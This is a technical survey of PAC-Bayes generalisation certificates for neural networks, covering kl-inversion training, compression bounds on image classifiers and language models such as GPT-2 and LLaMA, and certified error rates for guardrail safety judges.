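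In their running example, a function's inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, and a learner sees that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The candidates f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit these observations, but the second maps 0 to 9. The first belongs to the 361 functions of the form ax + b. Adding x³ − 4x² to each of these gives another set of 361 functions, which contains the second candidate. Under a uniform prior on either set, choosing a single function from it gives a divergence of ln 361, or about 5.9, so the bound on the gap is the same for both sets. But if the true function is f(x) = x, every function in the cubic set is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs.

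The full bound does distinguish the two priors once enough data arrive, because the training error r(Q) is then high for the cubic set. But it gives no reason to have expected the linear set to fit. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the VC dimension has the same symmetry, and that past experience alone cannot settle the choice of prior, since generalising from earlier problems to new ones is itself a learning problem. They propose a prior that gives more weight to short programs, with length measured relative to the information the learner already has. No computer can evaluate this prior exactly, and how closely the inductive biases of real networks resemble it is still an open question.

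## Training directly on the certificate

In most of the experiments so far, gradient descent minimised a relaxed bound such as f_quad with cross-entropy as the loss, but the certificate was computed by applying the kl bound to the number of mistakes. This mismatch leaves the certificate valid but can loosen it, by an amount that depends on the tuning. On MNIST with untrained priors, removing the mismatch lowered a fully connected network's certificate from 42.5% to 32.5%, but an earlier search over training settings had reached 31.6% without removing it. For a convolutional network, removing the mismatch lowered the certificate by about two percentage points.

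### Two closer approximations to the kl bound

In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor start with the relaxed bound. Write r for r(Q), R for R(Q) and b for (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n, as before. The derivation of f_quad replaced x(1 − x) with R under an integral from r to R. Since 1 − x is at most 1 − r on that range, R(1 − r) also works and is smaller, which gives

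kl(r‖R) ≥ (R − r)² / (2R(1 − r)).

Solving for R gives f_quad with b(1 − r) in place of b:

R ≤ ( √(r + b(1 − r)/2) + √(b(1 − r)/2) )².

The paper calls this bound TRP, for "Tighter Refined Pinsker". It always improves on f_quad, most visibly when r is large.

Their other inequality is

kl(r‖R) ≥ R − √(2rR − r²).

Both sides are zero at R = r. As R increases, the left side grows at the rate (1 − r)/(1 − R) − r/R and the right side at the rate 1 − r/√(2rR − r²). The left rate is at least as large, because (1 − r)/(1 − R) is at least 1 and the root is at most R. Solving for R gives

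R ≤ r + b + √(2rb).

This is the RTS bound, short for "Refined Tolstikhin-Seldin". It has b where the 2013 Tolstikhin-Seldin bound has 2b. f_quad can be written as r + b + √(2rb + b²), and RTS is the same expression without the b² under the root. With no training mistakes, f_quad equals 2b, while RTS equals b, which is close to the exact value, 1 − e^{−b}.

García-Pérez and colleagues find that TRP, RTS and the square-root bound between them cover every combination of r and b. Setting the formulas equal gives the boundaries:

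| Empirical error r | TRP is smallest | RTS is smallest | Square root is smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | b below 0.5 | b above 0.5 |
| 2% | b below 0.001 | b from 0.001 to 0.26 | b above 0.26 |
| 10% | b below 0.050 | b from 0.050 to 0.068 | b above 0.068 |
| 20% | b below 0.025 | never | b above 0.025 |
| 40% | b below 0.0006 | never | b above 0.0006 |
| 80% | whenever any of the three is below 100% | never | never |

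In the running example (60,000 examples, 2% empirical error and a divergence of 1,000), RTS gives 6.3%, TRP 6.7% and f_quad 6.8%, against 5.7% from kl inversion. Inversion is always tighter, so these formulas aren't needed for the final certificate and matter only as training objectives. The paper points out that, for training, the accuracy of a formula's value matters less than how the formula balances the gradient of the loss against the gradient of the divergence.

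### The gradient of the kl inversion

Training can also use the inverted bound itself. Let p be the certificate, so that kl(r‖p) = b and p is at least r. Nobody has to differentiate through the numerical search for p. Instead, differentiate both sides of the equation, which is known as implicit differentiation. The two partial derivatives of the binary kl are

∂kl/∂r = ln(r/p) − ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)),

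∂kl/∂p = (1 − r)/(1 − p) − r/p = (p − r)/(p(1 − p)).

A small change in r or b has to keep the equation true, so

∂p/∂b = p(1 − p)/(p − r),

∂p/∂r = [ p(1 − p)/(p − r) ] × ln( p(1 − r) / (r(1 − p)) ).

In the standing example, ∂p/∂r is about 1.58 and ∂p/∂b about 1.45. One more percentage point of training error therefore raises the certificate by about 1.6 points, and another 600 units of divergence, or 0.01 per example, raise it by about 1.5 points.

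The logarithm in ∂p/∂r is the value of λ/n that makes Catoni's bound tightest. A gradient step on the inverted kl bound therefore points in the same direction as a step on Catoni's objective λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P), with λ reset to its best value each time. Letarte and colleagues had reached the same objective in 2019 by minimising the version of Catoni's bound that holds for every λ, training λ/n together with the weights.

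Dziugaite and Roy avoided the inverted bound in training because it is nearly flat close to 100%. The formulas also explain this flatness, since both derivatives contain the factor p(1 − p)/(p − r), which is about 0.01 at the 99% certificate of their random-label run. The factor shrinks the gradient without changing its direction, so a larger learning rate can compensate.

García-Pérez and colleagues credit the technique to Germain and colleagues, who used it on linear classifiers in 2009. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet derived both derivatives and trained deep networks with them in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2022), although García-Pérez and colleagues suggest that work after 2009 overlooked the technique. The formula in the appendix of the 2025 paper has the wrong sign on the divergence term, so implementations should use the one in the main text.

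### Targeting mistakes through the cross-entropy

Using the formula for ∂p/∂r still requires a loss with a usable gradient. During training, the error rate and the rescaled cross-entropy stay nearly proportional as they fall, so García-Pérez and colleagues estimate the error rate as m times the cross-entropy, where m is the running average of the error rate divided by that of the cross-entropy. They evaluate p and its derivatives at the error rate and multiply the gradient of the cross-entropy by m.

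The experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 600 units, an untrained prior and all 60,000 MNIST training images. The reported errors are for the stochastic network.

| Objective | Loss it targets | KL(Q‖P)/n | Training error | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_quad | Cross-entropy | 0.033 | 30.1% | 29.2% | 42.5% |
| RTS | Cross-entropy | 0.065 | 17.4% | 16.3% | 33.5% |
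| kl inversion | Cross-entropy | 0.052 | 20.7% | 19.7% | 35.6% |
| f_quad | Mistakes | 0.083 | not given | not given | 34.5% |
| RTS | Mistakes | 0.164 | not given | not given | 32.9% |
| kl inversion | Mistakes | 0.136 | not given | not given | 32.5% |

Replacing f_quad with kl inversion lowers the certificate by 6.9 points when the target is cross-entropy, but by only 2.0 when the target is mistakes. The lower three rows are averages over ten random seeds. Single runs vary by about 0.6 points (two standard deviations) for kl inversion, 0.5 for RTS and 2.1 for f_quad. The averages are several times more precise, so they support the ranking of the three, although a single run of RTS could easily beat one of kl inversion.

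The correction lowers the weight on the divergence. At the kl-inversion solution in the third row, KL/n has 0.86 times the weight of cross-entropy. Targeting mistakes at the same point, with m about 3.6, reduces this to 0.37. The direction of the loss gradient does not change, so the method still uses a surrogate loss, but with a better weighting between the loss and the divergence.

RTS also beats kl inversion when both target cross-entropy, which is harder to explain. The difference more likely comes from the optimisation or the choice of run than from the formula. The paper's explanation is that RTS gives the divergence too little weight, which happens to help the certificate for mistakes, but at the kl-inversion solution RTS weights the divergence by 1.05, more than the exact 0.86. That solution also has a lower RTS value (18.8%) than the one RTS training found (19.6%), so RTS training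 did not reach the minimum of its own objective.

With a tuned multiplier on the divergence, all three objectives reach 31.5%, about the same as the 31.6% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified using plain f_quad and a search over settings. The newer objectives therefore save tuning but do not tighten the best certificate. Kl inversion aimed at mistakes comes within a percentage point of the optimum with no multiplier. The tuned posteriors have a KL/n of about 0.11, below the 0.136 in the last row, so the best multiplier there was above 1, which is why García-Pérez and colleagues speak of "modulating" the KL term instead of attenuating it.

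### CIFAR-10 and the claim to be first

The same three objectives, targeting classification error, gave these certificates on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks. Random guessing among the ten classes has an error of 90%.

| Layers | Weights | f_quad | RTS | kl inversion | Training error, kl inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9,946 | 84.1% | 74.5% | 73.8% | 58.7% |
| 4 | 315,722 | 82.3% | 77.3% | 75.8% | 57.6% |
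| 5 | 12,266 | above 90% | above 90% | 75.6% | 60.1% |

The best result guarantees that the network classifies about 26% of new images correctly. The paper gives no test errors for these networks, so the slack in the certificates is unknown. Larger networks ended with a divergence of zero and a vacuous bound.

On the five-layer network, training with f_quad and RTS never moved the posterior away from the prior, possibly because both objectives weight the divergence heavily. At the start of training, when the error is about 90% and b is about 0.0002, they weight the divergence about 48 times as heavily as the error, compared with about 15 times for kl inversion. A first step that lowers the error only slightly can therefore lower the exact bound without lowering the relaxations.

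The 2025 abstract describes these as the "first non-vacuous generalization bounds on CIFAR-10 for neural networks". This is wrong as worded, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had published CIFAR-10 certificates as low as 16.7% in 2021. Those certificates used priors trained on 50% or 70% of the images, while García-Pérez and colleagues centred their priors on random weights. They left out learned priors because they argue that, on CIFAR-10, the approach amounts to splitting the data into training and test sets.

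That is a fair reason to separate the two kinds of certificate. The conference version, *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor, 2026), narrows the claim to the first bounds on the error rate that are not "data-dependent". Even this seems too broad, because *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* reported an error bound of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 in 2022, using a data-independent prior and a compressed network. The claim may still hold for networks with Gaussian noise on every weight.

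### Networks whose expected mistakes have a gradient

The number of mistakes a single network makes has no useful gradient, but its average over random weights can change smoothly. If some of the noise can be averaged over exactly, gradient descent can reduce the expected number of mistakes directly.

Letarte and colleagues trained binary-activation networks, whose units output only +1 or −1, directly on the certificate. Each weight has Gaussian noise of variance 1, so a hidden unit with mean weights w_i outputs +1 on input x with probability ½ + ½ erf(w_i·x/(√2‖x‖)), where erf is the error function, a smooth curve from −1 to 1. The units are independent, so the probability of any pattern of hidden outputs is a product. With one hidden layer of d units, the average output F(x) is a sum over all 2^d patterns, and the chance of a mistake for a label y of +1 or −1 is (1 − y F(x))/2. The number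 of patterns grows from 1,024 for ten hidden units to about 10³⁰ for a hundred, so they sample patterns for larger layers.

To keep the calculation layer by layer in deeper networks, they treated each network as a tree with many copies of each early weight. The divergence counts every copy, so with three hidden layers of 100 units it multiplies the squared movement of the first layer's weights by 10,000. Biggs and Guedj avoided this penalty by sampling the hidden patterns one layer after another and computing an exact average only over the last layer.

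On the task of separating low from high MNIST digits, Letarte and colleagues certified an error of at most 16.0%, close to Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1% on the same task. The test error was 5.2%. With a prior trained on half of the images, the bound fell to 3.3% and the test error to 2.7%. These bounds apply to the random network. The error bound for the averaged network's predicted label is twice as large.

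### Conditionally Gaussian training

Biggs and Guedj's calculation covers two classes. Clerico and colleagues extended the idea to any number of classes and to ordinary activation functions. Their method, Cond-Gauss, only needs independent Gaussian weights in the last layer. At each step it draws the hidden layers' weights at random and runs the images through them. Given the resulting activations a_j of the last hidden layer, output i is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian too, with mean and variance

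M_i = Σ_j m_ij a_j + m_i, V_i = Σ_j s_ij² a_j² + s_i²,

where m_ij and s_ij are the mean and standard deviation of each weight, and m_i and s_i those of the output's bias. Different outputs are independent.

With two classes, the probability of a mistake on an image of class 1 is Φ((M_2 − M_1)/√(V_1 + V_2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If M_1 = 1, M_2 = 0 and both variances are 0.5, this is Φ(−1), or 15.9%. Raising M_1 to 1.1 lowers it to 13.6%, and gradient descent can use this change. A single network drawn at random would nearly always give the image the same label before and after.

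With more classes the probability has no simple formula. Cond-Gauss draws the outputs of all the wrong classes, takes the largest, and computes the chance that the correct output y falls below it:

Φ( (max_{i≠y} F_i − M_y) / √V_y ).

This estimate equals the probability of a mistake when averaged over draws, and its gradient averages to the correct gradient. The experiments used 100 draws per estimate. For objectives linear in the error, such as f_classic and f_lambda with λ fixed, the gradient of the whole objective is unbiased. For kl inversion it is only nearly unbiased, because the slope of the bound depends on the estimated error. On MNIST that slope varied by at most 2% over the range that contained most estimates.

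Clerico and colleagues compared this with ordinary cross-entropy training on a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST, with an untrained prior. For each objective, they searched a grid of momentum values, prior variances and weights on the divergence, and kept the best combination.

| Objective | Cross-entropy: test error | Cross-entropy: certificate | Cond-Gauss: test error | Cond-Gauss: certificate |
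|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_classic | 9.0% | 19.2% | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| f_quad | 5.8% | 15.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| f_lambda | 6.2% | 16.1% | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| kl inversion | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.4% | 13.6% |

Training on the expected mistakes gave a lower test error and a tighter certificate under every objective. The choice of objective hardly matters with Cond-Gauss, except for f_classic.

The 1.4-point gain under kl inversion is the most informative because that comparison involves no relaxation. Correcting the cross-entropy would take a multiplier of about 0.43 on the divergence, by the calculation for the fully connected network, and the grid included a nearby value, 0.5. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the direction of the gradient rather than its weighting. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that a multiplier is enough, but this assumes that the error rate is a function of the cross-entropy.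 That assumption seems to fail here, though on a different network from theirs.

Clerico and colleagues' main comparison is between their certificate of 13.5% and the 21.7% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had certified for a nearly identical network. More than two thirds of this improvement comes from the training schedule, the prior variance and the weight on the divergence rather than from Cond-Gauss, since Clerico and colleagues' own run of f_quad with cross-entropy already certified 15.9%.

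With learned priors, Cond-Gauss also gave tighter certificates than the 2021 experiments. On MNIST, with half of the images used for the prior, the certificate was 1.44%, compared with 1.55% in the 2021 experiments. On CIFAR-10, with the same split, it was 20.7% compared with 29.0% for a nine-layer network, and 18.6% compared with 19.5% for a 15-layer one. The better prior explains nearly all of the improvement. The nine-layer prior misclassified 19.3% of the 25,000 images it had not seen, and training the posterior lowered that error only to 19.1%. A test-set bound on the prior alone would be about 20.0%, tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificate of 20.7%.

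On the 15-layer network, Cond-Gauss could not noticeably lower the objective when it started from random weights, so Clerico and colleagues first trained the prior's means as an ordinary network with cross-entropy.

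## Compressed networks, from image classifiers to language-model judges

Most of the certificates so far needed noise on the weights and a KL penalty during training. Neither is necessary if one trains a network in the ordinary way, compresses it to a short file and puts all of Q's mass on the network that the file describes. Under a prior that favours short files, the KL divergence is little more than the length of the file, so compression keeps it small, as the penalty did during training.

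### A prior over file lengths

If Q puts all its probability on one network h, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)). This is infinite for a Gaussian prior, so the weights must come from a finite set of values. Rounding them to such a set is known as quantisation. The prior then comes from a code, a fixed rule that turns strings of bits into networks. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, give a network with a description of ℓ bits the prior probability

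P(h) = m(ℓ) 2^(−ℓ) / Z,

where m is any probability distribution over lengths and Z rescales the total to 1. At most 2^ℓ strings have length ℓ, so before rescaling the networks of that length share at most m(ℓ), and Z is at most 1. Hence

KL(Q‖P) ≤ ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/m(ℓ)).

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats, and each bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The last term accounts for encoding the length. Zhou and colleagues suggest spreading m evenly over all lengths up to 2^72 bits, which adds about 50 nats. Later authors put a short code for the length in front of the description, which adds less for small files.

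When a network makes no training mistakes, the kl bound on its risk is 1 − e^(−b), where b is roughly the divergence per example. If describing the network takes one bit per training example, the bound is 50%. Certifying a risk of 1.5% on MNIST requires a network that makes no training mistakes and can be described in about 1,300 bits.

The same arithmetic shows that the bound cannot certify a network that memorises random labels. Such a network encodes all n labels, and *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* shows by counting that almost no list of random labels can be described in far fewer bits than the list itself takes. With ten classes the list takes n log₂ 10 bits, so the divergence per example is at least about ln 10 and the kl bound is at least 1 − 1/10 = 90%, the error of guessing. Real labels are far more regular. The 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10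 take 20.3 KB, while the paper's best network, together with the bits needed to correct its predictions, takes 8.6 KB.

### Pruned networks on ImageNet

ImageNet contains about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhou and colleagues started from SqueezeNet, a network that its designers had already compressed to 0.47 MiB, or 2.7 million nats. That is more than two nats per image, so the margin in McAllester's square-root bound would exceed 100%. Zhou and colleagues used Catoni's bound because it is much tighter when the divergence per example is large. It limits the error to 98.6%, compared with 99.9% for guessing.

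They did better by compressing a network themselves. They trained a small MobileNet, deleted two thirds of its weights, rounded the rest to values from a short list, and recorded which weights remained and their values. This shrank the file from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB. At a training error of 35%, this size would give a limit of about 98.3%.

A file that specifies one network exactly wastes bits if its neighbours would do equally well. Zhou and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights and used a prior that mixes Gaussians centred on all the networks the code can describe. The noise blurs neighbouring values together, so Q no longer needs bits to distinguish them. This saving comes from the entropy of Q, just as a uniform choice among a hundred networks takes fewer bits than a choice of one. It came to 102 KiB and lowered the limit on the error rate to 96.5%. The limit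 on the chance that the right class is missing from the network's top five guesses was 89%. Both limits hold for the noisy network, not for the one in the file.

On MNIST, the same method compressed a small convolutional network to an effective 6.23 KiB and certified an error of at most 46%. Zhou and colleagues also checked that overfitting makes networks harder to compress. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. Removing half the weights barely reduced training accuracy in any version. Beyond that point, accuracy fell faster in the networks trained with more random labels.

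### Training in a random subspace

Pruning has to record where the surviving weights are. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* avoids this by never training most of the weights. It writes the D weights of the network as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random initialisation, P here is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and w is a vector of d trainable numbers. Anyone with the random seed can rebuild θ₀ and P, so the file only has to contain w. Gradient descent trains w on the ordinary loss. In a final phase it also adjusts the few values to which the entries of w will be rounded. Arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on the more common values, then writes out the result.

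For MNIST, the best setting was d = 1,000 with seven possible values. The entries take at most 1,000 × log₂ 7, or about 2,810 bits, and the list of values and their frequencies takes another 182. The whole network fits into fewer than 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, a sixteenth of the size Zhou and colleagues reached.

The paper chose d, the number of values and the learning rate by comparing the final bounds. This is valid because the description includes the choice. Picking one of eight listed settings adds three bits to the description.

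| Dataset | Guessing | Zhou and colleagues' method | Random subspace | Subspace around a pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | – |

All of these are upper bounds on the error rate at 95% confidence, computed without held-out images. (The text of the 2022 paper gives 94.1% for ImageNet, while its table gives 93.5%.) Most of the improvement comes from the subspace. With pruning in its place and the rest of the pipeline unchanged, the bound was 47.9% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

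The tighter limits partly come from worse networks, because the method keeps compressing as long as a shorter file lowers the limit by more than the extra mistakes raise it. The published sizes and the kl bound imply that the certified networks misclassified about 4% of the training images on MNIST, a third on CIFAR-10 and more than 70% on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues' network misclassified only 35% on ImageNet but needed a file almost eight times as large. On CIFAR-10 the bound also favoured small networks, with only slightly more weights than training images, although larger networks usually predict better.

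### Pretrained networks as part of the prior

The theorem requires only that θ₀ be chosen without using the examples in the bound, so θ₀ can be a network pretrained on another dataset instead of a random one. The file then describes only the difference between the pretrained network and the final one, and the prior favours networks close to the pretrained one.

Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1% (last column of the table). The pretrained network was larger than the one trained from scratch, but its description was shorter, 1.0 KB instead of 1.2 KB, because the new task needed only a small adjustment. Training and computing the bound both used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

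This differs from a learned prior, which uses up part of the data available for the certificate. The 2022 paper also computed certificates with learned priors, and on all six datasets the tightest one had d = 0. This means the network did not move from its prior, so the certificate was a test-set bound plus a small penalty.

### Language models, with documents as data

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the compression approach to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Neighbouring tokens depend on one another, so the paper treats each training document as one example. A document's loss, in bits per token, is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to each of its tokens.

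That loss has no upper limit, so they mixed each prediction with a uniform guess:

p(token) = (1 − α) p_model(token) + α/V,

where V is the size of the vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens. With α = 0.1 no token can cost more than 18.9 bits. The probability floor in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* had the same purpose. Lotfi and colleagues could choose α after training, because they counted it as part of the description.

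They then used the square-root bound for a list of networks with unequal shares, multiplied by the range of the loss. Evaluating the model on the whole collection would have taken eight graphics processors three days, so they scored a random 10,000 documents and added a second square-root term to account for the sampling error. At α = 0.1, this term adds about 0.23 bits.

To make the description short enough, Lotfi and colleagues combined two restrictions on training. The first, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices. The second generates those thin matrices from a random subspace, as the 2022 paper had done with whole networks. They called the combination SubLoRA. The table shows their results for the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2.

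| | SubLoRA | LoRA only | Subspace only | Ordinary training | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on bits per token | 12.12 | 13.09 | 14.59 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Limit on top-1 error | 96.4% | 100% | 96.5% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Measured bits per token, new text | 10.53 | 11.21 | 13.85 | 4.35 | – |

The certified model is far worse than the ordinary one. A loss of 4.35 bits per token is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 10.53 bits to choosing among almost 1,500. Lotfi and colleagues report that the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text.

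Lotfi and colleagues also certified models with up to 849 million weights and concluded that larger models have better bounds, but the evidence for a trend is thin. The bound on bits per token was 12.12 for the smallest model, 11.95 for one with 458 million weights and 12.01 for the largest, and the bounds on top-1 error show no clear pattern. They tuned the smallest model much more thoroughly, so the bounds for the larger ones might improve with more tuning.

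### Language models, with tokens as data

A language model's training set contains far more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) derived bounds that count tokens as data points, even though tokens are not independent.

Take any point in the text. Given the tokens so far, the model has some expected loss on the next token, and the actual loss differs from it by an error that averages zero whatever came before. A sequence of sums built from such errors is a martingale. Azuma's inequality shows that these sums stay about as small as sums of independent errors would. The square-root bound therefore holds with m, the number of tokens, in place of the number of documents:

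average expected loss ≤ average actual loss + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

where Δ is the range of the loss.

When each token counts as an example, ordinary compression is enough to give a nonvacuous bound. Lotfi and colleagues used published LLaMA models whose weights other researchers had rounded to two, three or four bits after training. The largest was LLaMA2-70B, with 70 billion weights. The data were Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. At two bits per weight, the description of the model is about 140 billion bits, or 97 billion nats, and the square-root term in the bound is 0.20. With α = 0.01 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the range Δ is about 21.6 bits, so the margin is a little over four bits per token. Uniform guessing has a loss of about 15 bits per token. If the examples were documents of a thousand tokens each, the margin would be about 32 times as large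 and the bound would be vacuous.

The guarantee is weaker, however. The left side averages over the contexts that occurred in the text, and only the next token is new, so the theorem does not limit the loss on contexts that never occurred. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this average is still informative because many different tokens can follow most contexts. They approximated it for GPT-2 models of several sizes by sampling the next tokens from a larger model, and found correlations of 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity on other tasks. But GPT-2 comes in only a handful of sizes, and any measure that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly with both.

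LLaMA models fine-tuned for conversation had looser bounds than the originals. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that this tuning made the models worse at predicting the next token.

Except where Zhou and colleagues added noise, a compression bound covers one fixed network, so predictions don't require drawing random weights. However, the bound covers the compressed network rather than the original. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) count this among the main limits of current bounds, which tend either to be vacuous for larger networks or to cover a modified version of the model.

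### Certifying a safety judge

Lamb and colleagues used compression to certify judges, language models that read a prompt and another model's response and decide whether the content is safe. A judge's risk is the chance that its verdict differs from the human label on a new prompt and response. They also certified the Brier score, the squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the label (0 or 1), which rewards well-calibrated probabilities. Both losses lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds apply without smoothing.

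They started from guardrail models that their developers had already trained to recognise unsafe content, and adapted them to each benchmark's labels. The guardrail model is fixed beforehand and belongs to the prior, so only the adaptation has to be encoded. Ordinary LoRA adaptations are much too long to give a useful bound. On the largest benchmark, their files took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits.

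A more economical adaptation, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of a frozen weight matrix W₀, which writes it as a product UΣVᵀ. It keeps only a few of the leading directions and trains

W = W₀ + UΣ ( v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u ) Vᵀ,

where the matrices P₁ to P_u are fixed and random, and only the u numbers v₁ to v_u change. In the tied version, all the matrices in one layer of the model share the same u numbers. With u = 1, a model with 32 layers has 32 trainable numbers.

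Lamb and colleagues rounded these numbers after training. At two bits, each number becomes −s, 0 or s, where s is a scale stored in 16 bits. If every layer has its own scale, the weights take 64 bits and the scales take 512. Their LoRA-GT variant shares one scale across all layers, which cuts the total from 576 bits to 64 + 16 = 80.

### From 80 bits to a certificate

The length also needs encoding. Lamb and colleagues use the Elias δ code, which takes

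⌊log₂ ℓ⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂ ℓ⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1

bits for a length ℓ, where the brackets mean rounding down. For ℓ = 80 this is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 bits. The total is 91 bits, and KL(Q‖P) is at most 91 ln 2, or about 63 nats.

Their smallest benchmark has 792 examples and their largest has 300,567, so 63 nats is 0.080 nats per example on the first and 0.00021 on the second. The bound adds ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) to the 63 nats. At δ = 0.05, this term is 6.7 for the small benchmark and 9.7 for the large one. Lamb and colleagues insert the sum into the version of Catoni's bound that holds for every λ at once. For a judge that errs on 20% of the training examples, the limits are as follows.

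| Examples | One shared scale, 80 bits | One scale per layer, 576 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 792 | 39.6% | 69.7% |
| 300,567 | 20.9% | 22.2% |

With 792 examples, the description length of the scales alone determines whether the error bound is better than a coin flip, and each additional bit raises the bound by about 0.1 percentage points. With 300,567 examples, description length has little effect, and nearly all of the bound is training error.

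In the actual certificates, the file also includes the random seed that regenerates P₁ to P_u, a one-bit flag that records whether a general-purpose compressor made the file shorter, and up to five bits for the choice among the settings tried. It does not include the learning rate or the number of training steps, because it only has to reproduce the network, not the search that found it.

We can use the best λ to decide how finely to round. In the 80-bit example with 792 examples, λ/n is 0.96, so one more training mistake raises the limit as much as 1.4 extra bits. Using four bits per number instead of two adds 64 bits, which lowers the limit only if it prevents more than about 46 mistakes, or 5.8% of the examples. With 300,567 examples, the same 64 bits lower the limit if they prevent more than about 810 mistakes, or 0.27%. This agrees with the experiments, in which two bits gave the tightest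 certificates on average on the two small benchmarks and four bits on the two large ones.

The result of rounding to two bits also depends on the scale. The smallest scale that avoids cutting off the largest number turns every number below a third of the maximum into zero. Searching over smaller scales reduced the average rise in training error caused by rounding from 12.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

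### Results on four benchmarks

Lamb and colleagues adapted five guardrail models: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. The table gives the ranges of the certificate and of the error rate on separate test sets across the five models. For ordinary LoRA, it uses the setting with the lowest test error, which slightly favors LoRA.

| Benchmark | Examples | LoRA: test error | LoRA-GT: test error | LoRA-GT: certificate |
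|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

Ordinary LoRA's certificate was vacuous in every case. LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss. The size of the guardrail model mattered much less than the length of the adaptation. The tightest certificate on BeaverTails, 16.9%, came from an 8-billion-weight model, and the 0.6-billion-weight model's was only half a percentage point looser.

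The Brier certificates on Egida range from 0.307 to 0.337. These are below the maximum loss of 1, but they don't guarantee better performance than a judge that always answers 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25 on any data. The certificates on BeaverTails, from 0.129 to 0.160, are well below 0.25.

The short description also makes the judges less accurate. On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT judges had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the LoRA judges. Lamb and colleagues call the loss of accuracy generally slight, but it was larger on the other benchmarks, at 3.1 to 9.2 points on Egida and 2.8 to 16.4 on Aegis. The largest loss was for the smallest Llama Guard on Aegis, whose error rose from 11.8% to 28.2%. Most of the loss on BeaverTails was present before rounding, so it comes from having so few trainable numbers.

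### Which bound to use

In Lamb and colleagues' comparison of bounds, the square-root bounds were looser by about 1.5 percentage points on average, and the two bounds behind f_quad and f_lambda were looser by about 6.9. The 80-bit example with 792 examples roughly reproduces both gaps. McAllester's bound gives 41.0% and f_quad gives 49.5%, against 39.6% for the kl and generalised Catoni bounds.

They attribute the larger gap to a penalty that grows with the square root of KL/n, but the square-root bounds have such a penalty too. The better explanation is that f_quad is looser than McAllester's bound when the risk is above 25%. On BeaverTails, where risks are lower and n is large, f_quad is tighter in the same example, at 21.0% against 21.1% for McAllester's bound.

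### The comparison with held-out examples

Lamb and colleagues present the certificates as most useful when labelled examples are scarce, because they require no held-out data. They compared the certificates with test-set bounds computed by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the data. The PAC-Bayes certificate was tighter by up to 27 points on Egida at small fractions, though the smallest fraction there, 0.1%, is a single example. The test-set bound became tighter once they held out about 10% of Egida or OpenAI Moderation, or 1% of Aegis. On BeaverTails the two stayed within three points of each other.

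The worked example suggests that even fewer held-out examples would be enough. A test-set bound from 34 held-out examples with a 20% error rate is also 39.6%. Holding out 34 of the 792 examples should hardly affect a judge with 32 trainable parameters, although an unlucky draw of so few examples could give a much worse bound.

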